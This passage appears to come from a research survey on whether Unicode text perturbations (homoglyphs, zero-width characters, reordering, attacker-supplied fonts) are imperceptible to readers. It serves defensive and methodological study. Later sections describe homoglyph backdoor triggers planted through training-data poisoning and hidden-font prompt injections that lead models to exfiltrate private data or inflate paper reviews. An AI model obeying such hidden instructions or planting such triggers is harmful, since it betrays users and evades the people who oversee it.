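How similar two letters look also depends on the letters around them. For example, "y" and "z" seem more alike beside a round "o" than beside an "s", which resembles the "z". *A method for studying the contextual similarity of characters* (Březina, 2026) measured this effect with 1,721 participants. Each participant saw 56 groups of three letters and clicked on the letter in each group that differed most from the other two. The study covered 28 typefaces in the Latin, Cyrillic and Devanagari scripts.

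Březina then tried to predict the choices for Arial using an earlier study's ratings of letter pairs. The ratings predicted the most popular choice in 79 percent of the groups but explained only 36 percent of the variation in how many people chose each letter. Image-similarity scores such as SSIM also usually compare characters in pairs, so they could misjudge how odd a homoglyph looks inside a word.

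The typeface affected some choices. Answers differed significantly between Futura and PT Serif for 22 of the 56 groups they shared, but between Calibri and Century Schoolbook for only 5 of 56. In the group "g", "q" and "y", participants who saw the letters in Futura clearly favored "y" as the odd one out. Many who saw them in PT Serif chose "g", probably because its shape in that typeface is more complex, with two closed loops.

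People who design letters made significantly different choices from non-designers in all three scripts, although the two groups agreed on the odd one out in about 80 percent of cases. A typeface designer's check of an attack for visible flaws may therefore not reliably show what ordinary readers would notice.

Surprisingly, people who weren't fluent readers of Cyrillic or Devanagari agreed with one another about similarity slightly more than fluent readers did. Březina suggests that they may have examined the unfamiliar shapes more carefully, or that fluent readers' knowledge of the script interfered with their judgments. This weakens the assumption that a moderator who can't read a script will miss an oddly shaped letter. But only 27 participants in the Cyrillic part were non-fluent, and agreeing about similarity is different from noticing an error.

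The experiment can't show whether readers would notice a Cyrillic letter in an English word. All three letters in a group came from the same script and typeface, no two were the same character, and participants had to choose one even if none stood out. The letters were also much larger than normal text.

### Spotting a change without the original

Struppek and colleagues say it is almost impossible to recognise a character from another script when it appears unexpectedly. For *Human Factors in Homograph Attack Recognition* (2019), Thao, Sawaya and colleagues showed 18 web addresses to 2,067 internet users in Japan, who judged whether each was safe and explained why. The researchers then read all the explanations to separate people who had identified the change from those who had guessed or given a vague reason.

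| Addresses | Participants who judged them unsafe | Participants who also gave a valid reason |
|---|---|---|
| Four look-alikes with an SSIM of at least 0.999 | 31–63% | 0–0.2% |
| Seven look-alikes with a lower SSIM | 69–92% | 8–23% |
| Seven genuine addresses | 68–94% | Not applicable |

The ranges show the lowest and highest result for an address in each group. Three of the first four addresses looked identical to the real ones, and nobody gave a valid reason for suspecting them. Even so, 63 percent of participants judged the false PayPal address unsafe, compared with 32 percent for the false Amazon address and 31 percent for the false Google address. None of the three had a visible flaw, so the difference probably reflects how well people knew or trusted the companies.

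Participants were as suspicious of the genuine addresses as of the visibly altered ones. Some of the genuine addresses were unfamiliar, such as amazonaws.com, which belongs to Amazon's cloud computing service. Measuring only how often participants rejected the altered addresses would have greatly overestimated their ability to see the changes.

The share of people who gave a valid reason probably underestimates how many noticed the change. For "goole.co.jp", which lacks a "g", only 8 percent gave a valid reason, while another 61 percent judged the address unsafe but gave a wrong or vague reason. Some of these people may have sensed that the word looked odd without finding the missing letter, so the share who noticed could be between 8 and 69 percent.

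SSIM also poorly predicted which visible changes people could explain. "Goole.co.jp" scored 0.838, partly because Thao and colleagues compared it with google.com, which has a different ending. For "Paypâl.com", 17 percent of participants gave a valid reason for rejecting it, although its score of 0.993 would suggest a much less noticeable change.

These participants were in Japan and were judging Latin letters, so people who read English every day might do better. They also knew that some addresses might be unsafe, so the task was more like checking addresses after a warning than ordinary browsing.

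People may also miss lookalike letters more often in familiar brand names than in common words. In *Dissociating the Effects of Visual Similarity for Brand Names and Common Words*, Rocabado, Labusch and colleagues (2024) asked 68 Spanish speakers to decide whether strings of letters were real words, counting brand names as words. Participants wrongly accepted 11.6 percent of brand names with a similar-looking wrong letter, such as "anazon", but 2.5 percent of those with a less similar one, such as "atazon". For common words, the figures were 3.2 and 2.5 percent, a difference too small to show a real effect.

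The researchers suggest that people remember the appearance of brand names because they usually see them in the same design, whereas they see common words in many typefaces. If so, studies of fake web addresses, which usually imitate brands, may overestimate how often people miss a changed letter in the ordinary words of an insult or a news report. The comparison is indirect, because replacing an "m" with an "n" is a bigger change than replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а", and because the participants were checking every string for errors.

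### Reading for meaning

Skilled readers recognise words quickly and can tolerate a lot of distortion. In *Can I Order a Burger at rnacdonalds.com?*, Marcet and Perea (2018) tested whether "rn" can stand in for "m" during the first moments of word recognition. They used masked priming. Participants saw a row of # symbols for half a second, then a lowercase string for 50 milliseconds, then a string in capitals. They decided as quickly as possible whether the capitals formed a Spanish word.

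The brief string was either the same word, a version with a look-alike pair of letters ("rn" for "m" or "cl" for "d"), or a control with a less similar pair. The table gives the average time participants took to recognise real words:

| Type of brief string | Example | Tahoma, 30 students | Calibri, 36 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same word | documento | 573 ms | 604 ms |
| Look-alike pair | docurnento | 576 ms | 610 ms |
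| Control | docusnento | 595 ms | 620 ms |

In both fonts, the look-alike helped almost as much as the correct word. Its advantage over the control was larger in Tahoma, probably because that font puts the "r" and "n" closer together. The result suggests that the visual system doesn't fully separate the two letters at first, despite the visible gap between them.

This experiment doesn't show that readers would fail to notice "rn" in an email. Participants saw the string for only a twentieth of a second before the capitals replaced it, and they didn't have to report what they saw. In similar experiments, "jugde" helped people recognise JUDGE, and "M4TERI4L" helped them recognise MATERIAL, even though anyone with time to look can see the digits.

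Marcet and Perea discuss a theory in which this early uncertainty disappears as the reader takes in more of the word. They still conclude that people could easily misread "rnicrosoft.com" as the real address. That is plausible for a quick glance, but the experiment didn't measure how often readers would still make the mistake after a second look.

Readers can still confuse some similar-looking letters when they see a word for longer than 50 milliseconds. In *One more trip to Barcetona*, Perea, Labusch and colleagues (2023) showed participants misspelled city names for 200 milliseconds. Participants often accepted "Barcetona" as a word, but not "Barcesona", whose wrong letter looks less like the "l" in Barcelona. An email stays on the screen for much longer, although a reader may look at each word only briefly.

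None of these experiments asked people to read a passage for its content. Rocabado, Perea and Duñabeitia (2023) came closer to everyday conditions in *Misspelled logotypes*, where participants incidentally encountered correct and misspelled logos in a virtual reality scene. The misspellings swapped the order of letters, so the study can't show how people would react to homoglyphs.

Marcet and Perea suggest tracking people's eyes as they read sentences that contain look-alike letters. This could show whether readers pause at an altered word or go back to it. Researchers would still need to ask readers whether they noticed anything, because people can hesitate over a word without knowing why.

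People can read a character correctly and still see that it looks odd, as with the altered digits in the homework questions from Alexander and colleagues, so testing whether readers understood the text wouldn't be enough to show whether they noticed the changes.

### Searching after a warning

A warning can lead people to zoom in, change the font or inspect the stored characters, though it can't by itself reveal a difference that isn't in the image. If a warning raised the chance of noticing each of five imperfect homoglyphs from 2 to 20 percent, and those chances were independent, the chance of noticing at least one would rise from about 10 to 67 percent.

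These percentages are only illustrative, because the studies above didn't measure detection of the same altered text with and without a warning. Thao and colleagues report that a background in computer science gave participants no measurable advantage at first, but began to matter soon after the researchers explained the attack. Security knowledge helped from the start. A warning may therefore help some readers much more than others.

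In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) used homoglyphs to plant backdoors in language models. This involves adding altered examples to a model's training data so that it learns to give a chosen output whenever a trigger appears. They write that their triggers "can fool both modern language models and human inspection", but the paper reports no test of the homoglyph triggers with human readers.

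One of the paper's examples makes the claim doubtful. It replaces the first three letters of "Unfortunately" with a mathematical bold italic "U", a Fraktur "n" (an old German style of lettering) and a monospaced "f". Mathematicians use these characters because their styles look different. In a font that draws them as intended, an inspector reading the sentence would probably notice three styles in one word.

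More replacements also made the attack more effective. When the trigger was at the start of a toxic comment, the success rate rose from 83.7 percent with one replaced character to 98.7 percent with three. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a stronger trigger and a less visible one.

Someone inspecting the training data may never see a trigger. Li, Liu and colleagues achieved nearly 98 percent success after altering 0.3 percent of the comments in the training data. Someone who checked 100 comments at random would have about a 26 percent chance of seeing any altered ones. A backdoor can therefore go undetected in a large dataset even if its homoglyphs are easy to see.

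### Zero-width and reordered text

No published experiment seems to have tested whether ordinary readers notice zero-width characters or reordered text. The studies above used homoglyphs, altered letter shapes or misspellings. The closest evidence comes from researchers' own inspections of the characters, such as the one Li, Eichler and colleagues used to reduce 235 candidate invisible characters to 130. They knew what to look for, so their check was more like searching after a warning than normal reading.

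Human tests would be most useful where an attack leaves a small trace. A reader who sees "trans" at the end of one line and "fer" at the start of the next may notice the break but blame the website. Researchers should therefore ask participants separately whether they saw anything unusual and whether they suspected tampering.

A reordered number may look normal. If a message displays account 1234 but stores 4321, the reader can detect the problem only by comparing the number with another source, such as an old invoice or the translated message.

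### Clues that appear when people use the text

A reader who sees nothing wrong may still notice a change when they edit the text, search it or hear it read aloud. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens, so the examples below are based mainly on how software handles the stored characters.

Moving the cursor through text can reveal some changes. In some editors, if "paypal" contains U+200B, moving through it with the arrow keys takes seven presses instead of six, and the cursor appears to stay still for one of them. U+200C and U+200D are less likely to have this effect because Unicode's rules for dividing text group them with the preceding letter. In reordered text, the cursor may jump, as it did in some code editors with Trojan Source. Someone who only reads the message won't see either effect.

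If someone can see "paypal" on a page but the browser's search can't find it, the word may contain a homoglyph. A zero-width joiner or non-joiner may not make the search fail, because search software should normally ignore it. The reader also needs a reason to search for a word they can already see, and may blame the search function when it fails. In the attack with an altered drug name, the search finds the attacker's websites, so the reader sees no failure.

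A spell checker will usually mark an English word in which a Cyrillic letter replaces a Latin one, because the word isn't in its dictionary. Li, Liu and colleagues accept that a word-error checker could easily filter out their homoglyph triggers, although it might also delete legitimate mathematical symbols. They designed a second attack, which uses fluent computer-generated sentences as triggers, partly to avoid this defence.

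A spell-checker helps readers only if they see its marks. Many programs check text as the user types it but don't check received messages. A mark under a brand name may also mean only that the name isn't in the dictionary. The result for zero-width characters depends on whether the spell-checker ignores them. A spell-checker is also unlikely to flag a reordered account number.

People who are blind or have low vision often use screen readers, which speak text aloud or send it to a braille display. Screen readers normally work from the stored text, so a perfect visual match does not protect the attacker. A screen reader might pronounce a Cyrillic "а" normally, name it as a separate letter, switch to another voice or skip it, depending on the software and its language settings. A zero-width space could split a word in two, and the extra letters in a deletion attack could make a word unintelligible.

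In the account-number example, a screen reader that follows the stored order would say 4321, the same number the translation model receives, while a sighted colleague would see 1234. The listener might have no reason to question the number unless the two people compared numbers. There also seem to be no published tests of these attacks with screen-reader users.

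## How should a threat model state imperceptibility?

A threat model, which sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do, should define imperceptibility by stating which observer must be unable to tell two strings apart, in which rendering environment and during which task. The observer matters because a sighted reader and a screen-reader user can get different account numbers from the same message, and the environment and task matter just as much.

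### The relation

Call the original string s and the altered one s′. An observer o sees one of them in environment E while carrying out task t, and may report that something is wrong with the text. The change is imperceptible within a tolerance ε if:

P(report | s′, E, o, t) − P(report | s, E, o, t) ≤ ε

The second probability accounts for false alarms. The right tolerance depends on how much a report would harm the attacker. A spammer can keep going after many reports, but a single report may be enough to stop someone hiding a flaw in a program.

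If both strings produce the same pixels in E, the difference is zero for anyone who only looks at the screen, which corresponds to the first condition of the 2021 definition. The difference may be larger for someone who also searches the text or moves a cursor through it, so the task description has to include such actions.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) proposed a similar test for attacks that replace words with synonyms. The paper describes an attack by its goal, such as making a classifier give the wrong answer, and by constraints on the altered text. The constraints can cover meaning, grammar, the number of changed characters and "non-suspicion", and which ones apply depends on the situation. In the non-suspicion test, judges see a shuffled mix of real and altered texts and guess which are altered. An altered text passes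 if the share of judges who call it altered is no higher than a chosen threshold.

The test used by Morris and colleagues doesn't specify a rendering environment, because a synonym is a visibly different word in any font. They write that two different texts are "never entirely indistinguishable". That is true of the stored characters, but a zero-width character can leave every pixel unchanged in some rendering environments.

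### Every environment, one environment or most of them

In a threat model, "imperceptible" can mean that the perturbed text looks identical to the original in every environment in a stated set, in one environment the attacker can predict, or with a stated probability across the environments readers use.

A threat model can claim that a perturbation is imperceptible in every environment in a set. This claim suits a text whose readers the attacker can't foresee, such as a document that people will copy from site to site. The researcher has to list the environments rather than claim all of them, because someone could always design a font that draws U+200B as a box. Other researchers can check the claim easily, because one counterexample from the list disproves it.

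This claim also requires the most testing. With three sets of fonts, five text sizes, 60 window widths and two paragraph directions, each altered string needs 1,800 comparisons with its original. The claim limits the attacker, too, to characters that remain imperceptible in the least favourable environment.

**One predictable environment.** An attacker may know that a company's moderators all use the same browser and moderation tool. A change then has to go unnoticed only there, which leaves many more characters to choose from. But this knowledge can go out of date. Visual Studio Code, for example, began to highlight look-alike letters one monthly release after it began to show bidirectional controls.

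Before choosing the change, the attacker also has to predict which font and renderer the reader will use. A researcher who tries ten fonts and reports the one in which the change is hardest to see has shown only that such a font exists. The claim of imperceptibility also doesn't cover anyone who later opens the text in a different font or renderer.

A threat model can state imperceptibility as the probability that a reader won't see the change. This suits spam and public comments, which reach people with many kinds of device. It requires data on which devices those people use, and the change can be obvious to one group of readers even when the average probability is high.

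Suppose that 50 percent of a forum's readers use Android, 30 percent use Apple devices and 20 percent use Windows. A look-alike letter that matches everywhere except on Windows would work for 80 percent of readers. That might satisfy a spammer, but if 1,000 people read a comment, about 200 of them could see the odd letter, and a moderator might act on a single report.

### How many look-alikes does each claim allow?

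The choice of claim affects how many look-alike pairs an attacker can use. Of the 2,402 pairs in Whisper Security's dataset, only 400 (17 percent) match in all three sets of browser fonts, so an attacker who needs a match on Android, Apple and Windows devices can use only those 400.

All three sets of fonts match on 400 pairs, and each of the other 2,002 pairs matches in one or two sets. The total across the three sets is therefore between 3 × 400 + 2,002 = 3,202 and 3 × 400 + 2 × 2,002 = 5,204 matches, an average of 1,067 to 1,735 per set. An attacker who knows which set the target uses has, on average, 2.7 to 4.3 times as many pairs to choose from as one who needs a match in all three.

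These figures describe pairs of characters, not the share of a text that an attacker can change. An attacker who needs only one replacement for "a" can use the Cyrillic letter and ignore the rest. The loss matters more when the attacker has to alter particular letters or make many changes.

### Who must not notice?

Researchers often require imperceptibility without saying whom the attacker has to deceive. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised this requirement in papers on defending machine-learning systems. They recommended starting from a real system and asking what its attackers can do.

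They distinguish five kinds of attacker by the inputs each may use. The table pairs each kind with an example involving text:

| Attacker's options | Example | What the attacker needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change to a given input | A look-alike letter in existing code | The reviewer sees no difference from the original |
| Any change that preserves a given input's content | A banned book shared among willing readers | They can still read the book |
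| Any input that looks genuine | A payment request with a reordered account number | The recipient finds nothing odd |
| Any input that delivers certain content | Spam | The recipient understands the offer |
| Any input at all | An automated request to a model's API | Nothing, if nobody reads it |

Code reviewers are the hardest to deceive because a comparison tool shows them the old and new lines together. Even identical glyphs may not fool them, since the tool marks the line as changed. In the curl example, the look-alike letter was part of a large cleanup, which gave the reviewers an innocent reason for the marked line. A threat model for code review should therefore describe what else is in the change and which warnings the review website shows.

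A spam recipient only has to understand the message. The phishers described in *Fall of Giants* could also have succeeded without deceiving everyone, although a visible flaw would have left them with fewer victims.

Some readers even cooperate with the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of people watching an illegal stream of a boxing match, who will accept odd cropping if it keeps the stream online. Morris and colleagues make the same point about people who download illegal PDFs. These readers know someone has altered the document and don't mind as long as the meaning stays the same.

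If someone uses hidden characters to get an insult past an automatic moderation filter, the intended victim still has to be able to read the insult. A human moderator can read it too, and can remove the comment without noticing the hidden characters. Invisibility helps the attacker mainly by concealing the attempt to evade the filter. Gilmer and colleagues note that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone detects it. Invisibility matters more if the moderators can't read the language and depend on a translation that the attack has corrupted.

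In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling real case in which an attacker needed an indistinguishable change. Code review comes closer to such a case than their examples, which mostly involve images, video and sound, but even there an attacker could write flawed code that looks reasonable instead of disguising one letter. For most other texts, the reader has no original for comparison, so the altered text only has to look genuine.

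Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker receives a fixed input or can choose one. Boucher and colleagues' experiments started from fixed sentences, but a spammer can write the message from scratch and reword it until it needs only a few reliable look-alike characters. Ordinary misspellings might also work just as well. Gilmer and colleagues compare elaborately altering a stop sign with knocking it over, which is easier and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

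### Software as an observer

An attacker may have to deceive software as well as people. Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, studied look-alike and invisible characters as watermarks, which are hidden marks that someone can later use to check where a text came from. They covered 40 language varieties and considered three ways in which a substituted character might attract attention:

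- A program detects a mixture of scripts.
- Unicode restricts the character's use in identifiers, such as usernames.
- A reader sees a different glyph.

These checks can give different results. A Cyrillic "а" in an English word can look exactly like the Latin letter but trigger the script detector. A full-width Latin letter, which Unicode includes for East Asian text, passes the detector but usually looks too wide. A language can therefore seem well suited to hidden changes under one check and badly suited under another, and Nemecek and colleagues chose not to combine the checks into a single score.

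A perturbation that must go unnoticed by more observers can use fewer characters. Nemecek and colleagues found that substitutions could hide an average of 4.78 bits per character of English text when they allowed every substitute, but only 1.42 bits when they allowed only the substitutes that Unicode permits in identifiers. These figures measure a watermark's capacity, not an attack's success, but the same restriction would also leave an attacker with fewer substitutes.

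People who inspect stored characters can raise false alarms too. Nemecek and colleagues describe how, in April 2025, the education company Rumi reported unusual narrow spaces in long answers from two OpenAI models. People took them for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training. In an experiment with trained inspectors, some of the unaltered examples should therefore contain unusual characters that don't come from tampering.

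### How many changes, and how many readers?

If a reader notices each change independently, with the 2 percent chance assumed earlier, the probability of noticing at least one of n changes is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This gives 10 percent for 5 changes and 64 percent for 50.

The same formula can convert an accepted risk of detection into a perturbation budget. An attacker who accepts a 10 percent chance of detection can make at most 5 changes. At 5 percent the limit is 2, and at 1 percent even one change is too many. The budget also depends on how many people read the text. Ten readers of a text with 5 changes have 50 chances between them to notice something, so the probability that at least one does is again 64 percent.

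These results change completely if the 2 percent comes from differences between environments. Suppose 2 percent of readers use a program that draws every zero-width character as a box, and the other 98 percent see nothing unusual. A randomly chosen reader still has a 2 percent chance of seeing any particular change, but the changes are no longer independent:

| Chance that somebody notices | 5 changes, 1 reader | 50 changes, 1 reader | 5 changes, 10 readers | 50 changes, 10 readers |
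|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reader notices each change independently | 10% | 64% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% of readers see every change and the rest see none | 2% | 2% | 18% | 18% |

In the second row, the risk grows with the number of readers but not with the number of changes. The claim by Boucher and colleagues that an attacker can increase the budget without limit is strongest here. This row fits zero-width characters between letters that have no ligature or kerning, and reorderings within a single number. Homoglyphs with slightly different glyphs are closer to the first row.

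In many attacks, whether a reader notices the change depends on both the reader's attention and the rendering environment. An altered letter might be obvious to the few readers whose software uses a fallback font, and slightly odd to everyone else. A threat model that gives a single probability should therefore specify how much of it comes from each factor.

### When the attacker supplies the font

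The attacks described so far change only the stored text, and the reader's device or website supplies the font. Web pages and PDFs can carry their own fonts, so an attacker who creates the page or PDF also controls part of the rendering environment. The font can display ordinary stored letters as completely different ones, so the sentence a reader sees can differ from the one stored in the file.

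*Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests hidden content against language models that read web pages and uploaded documents. The attacker creates the page or file but has no access to the model or the user's question. In the first scenario, the attacker tries to get the model to pass a hidden message on to the user. This worked for messages about companies 70 percent of the time in PDFs and 47 percent on web pages, and for messages about politics 63 percent of the time in PDFs and 20 percent on web pages. The second scenario tests whether a hidden instruction can make a model with email access send out private information from earlier in the conversation. The success rate varied with the sensitivity of the information and the wording of the instruction.

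In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied the method to peer review. They had 12 language models review 898 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, with and without a hidden instruction to review the paper favourably. A person reading the altered version saw ordinary text, such as a copyright notice, in place of the instruction. In a substantial fraction of cases, the instruction raised a low-scoring paper to a rating that would normally lead to acceptance, but the effect differed sharply between model families.

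For these attacks, the researcher has to compare the altered text in the attacker's font with the intended text in an ordinary font, rather than draw both strings in the same environment. The first version of the claim, that the change is invisible in every environment of a set, can hold only if every environment uses the attacker's font. This excludes text messages, most comment boxes and source code, because plain text doesn't include a font.

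This attack is also more noticeable than a homoglyph when it fails. If a browser blocks the supplied font, the reader sees the stored sentence instead of one slightly odd letter. Someone who copies the text into another program would also see the stored sentence, and a screen reader would normally read it aloud.

Filters for unusual characters don't help, because the stored letters can be ordinary. OCR can help, but only if the defender renders the text in the document's own font. Boucher and colleagues' OCR defence rendered all text in Unifont, so it would have passed the hidden sentence to the model.

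*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) defines the problem by comparing the claims a person can see in a document with the claims in the text that software extracts from it, rather than by comparing pixels. The extracted text should not add important claims that are missing from the page or contradict it, and it should not omit anything that would change the result of the user's task.

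This definition works well for supplied fonts and for the reordered account number, where the reader and the model receive different facts. It is less useful when a zero-width character makes a classifier mislabel an insult. In that case the reader and the model receive the same words, so the claims match even though the attack has succeeded. A threat model may therefore need both definitions.

Liu and Ming also show that a threat model needs to describe the software on the model's side precisely. They tested 25 kinds of mismatch between displayed and extracted text, not all involving fonts, on seven commercial AI services. Each service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of them. The results depended mainly on the software that prepared the document, and the same model could receive different text through an API and through a chat website. One website appeared to read short PDFs as images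 but switch to extracted text for longer ones. Naming the model isn't enough, because the length of the document can determine whether the attack reaches it.

### Do a few common fonts settle the question?

Boucher and colleagues respond to doubts about fonts by arguing that "a small number of fonts dominate the modern world of computing". This argument holds up well for most zero-width characters in English text, because an attacker has little reason to worry about a font that almost nobody uses.

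The argument that a few fonts dominate is weaker for homoglyphs, because those fonts can still differ in whether two characters look alike, as Whisper Security's pairs show. But it does make testing practical, since a researcher can cover a large share of readers by checking three or four common font sets.

The argument doesn't apply to failures with causes other than the font. A popular font won't remove the stray letters that a deletion attack leaves on a web page, keep a word containing U+200B on one line, or set a paragraph's direction.

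With many of the attackers in the table, these attacks matter even when people can see them, so developers should fix such weaknesses without waiting for proof that readers would miss the changes.

But visibility still matters when researchers compare attacks. With a budget of 10, the four classes had success rates similar to those of five older methods that used misspellings or changed words. Boucher and colleagues presented invisibility as the advantage of the new attacks, but they lose that advantage if a reader's software reveals the changes.

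A synonym attack's success rate can depend heavily on how strictly its constraints are enforced. Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler, a synonym attack that was supposed to preserve a text's meaning and look natural. On short movie reviews, it succeeded 86.6 percent of the time, but judges could tell real texts from altered ones with 69.2 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. When the researchers required closer synonyms and rejected new grammatical errors, the judges' accuracy fell to 58.8 percent and the attack's success rate fell to 10.6 percent.

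*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* found that TextFooler outperformed an earlier attack in published results because its constraints were looser, not because it searched better. Under the same constraints, the earlier attack succeeded more often. Research on Unicode attacks could make the same mistake by comparing a homoglyph attack that uses the whole confusables list with one that uses only the intentional list.

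A fair success rate would count an altered text only if it changes the model's output and passes the visibility test. Deletions would score zero on a web page, even when they change the model's output. The rate for zero-width characters would probably drop only slightly in English, while the rate for homoglyphs would depend on the font and the number of changes.

### What a paper should report

The limitations section by Nemecek and colleagues is a useful example to follow. They explain that their measurements depend on a fixed order of fallback fonts and not on any particular device. They also describe a case where the shaping engine changes the result. In Arabic, the invisible characters they studied could carry 1.57 bits per character with Apple's Core Text, but none when HarfBuzz shaped certain Apple fonts.

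They also report that they didn't measure 178 of the 320 combinations of language, engine and invisible character. They decided 32 of these by rule and assumed that the other 146 were safe. For homoglyphs, they report both a chosen threshold and the number of exact pixel matches, so readers can see how much the result depends on the threshold. They state that they ran no study with people.

A paper that calls a text perturbation imperceptible should report:

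- **Fonts:** the name and version of each font, the order of the fallback fonts, and whether the attacker supplies any of them.
- **Software:** the application, shaping engine and operating system, with version numbers, and any settings that reveal hidden characters.
- **Layout:** the text sizes, screen resolution, window widths, language and paragraph direction.
- **Changes:** the characters used, their positions and the number in each text.
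- **Comparison:** whether the images have to match exactly, and otherwise the measure and threshold.
- **Observers:** how many people took part, whether they read the script fluently, whether they had a warning, and how often they flagged unaltered text. If nobody took part, the paper should say so.
- **Task:** how long people saw the text, what they had to do with it, and whether they could see the original, copy the text or inspect its characters. Gilmer and colleagues note that time and motivation both affect whether someone finds a difference.
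- **Scope:** whether the claim covers every listed environment, one predicted environment or a stated share of readers, and which combinations the researchers left untested.

For the account-number message, a complete claim might be that the altered and plain sentences produce identical pixels in named versions of Chrome and Firefox on Windows 11, in 16-pixel Segoe UI, in left-to-right paragraphs and at every window width from 300 to 1,200 pixels. The claim would apply to recipients who read the message but don't copy it. The researchers would also state that they didn't test right-to-left pages or screen readers.
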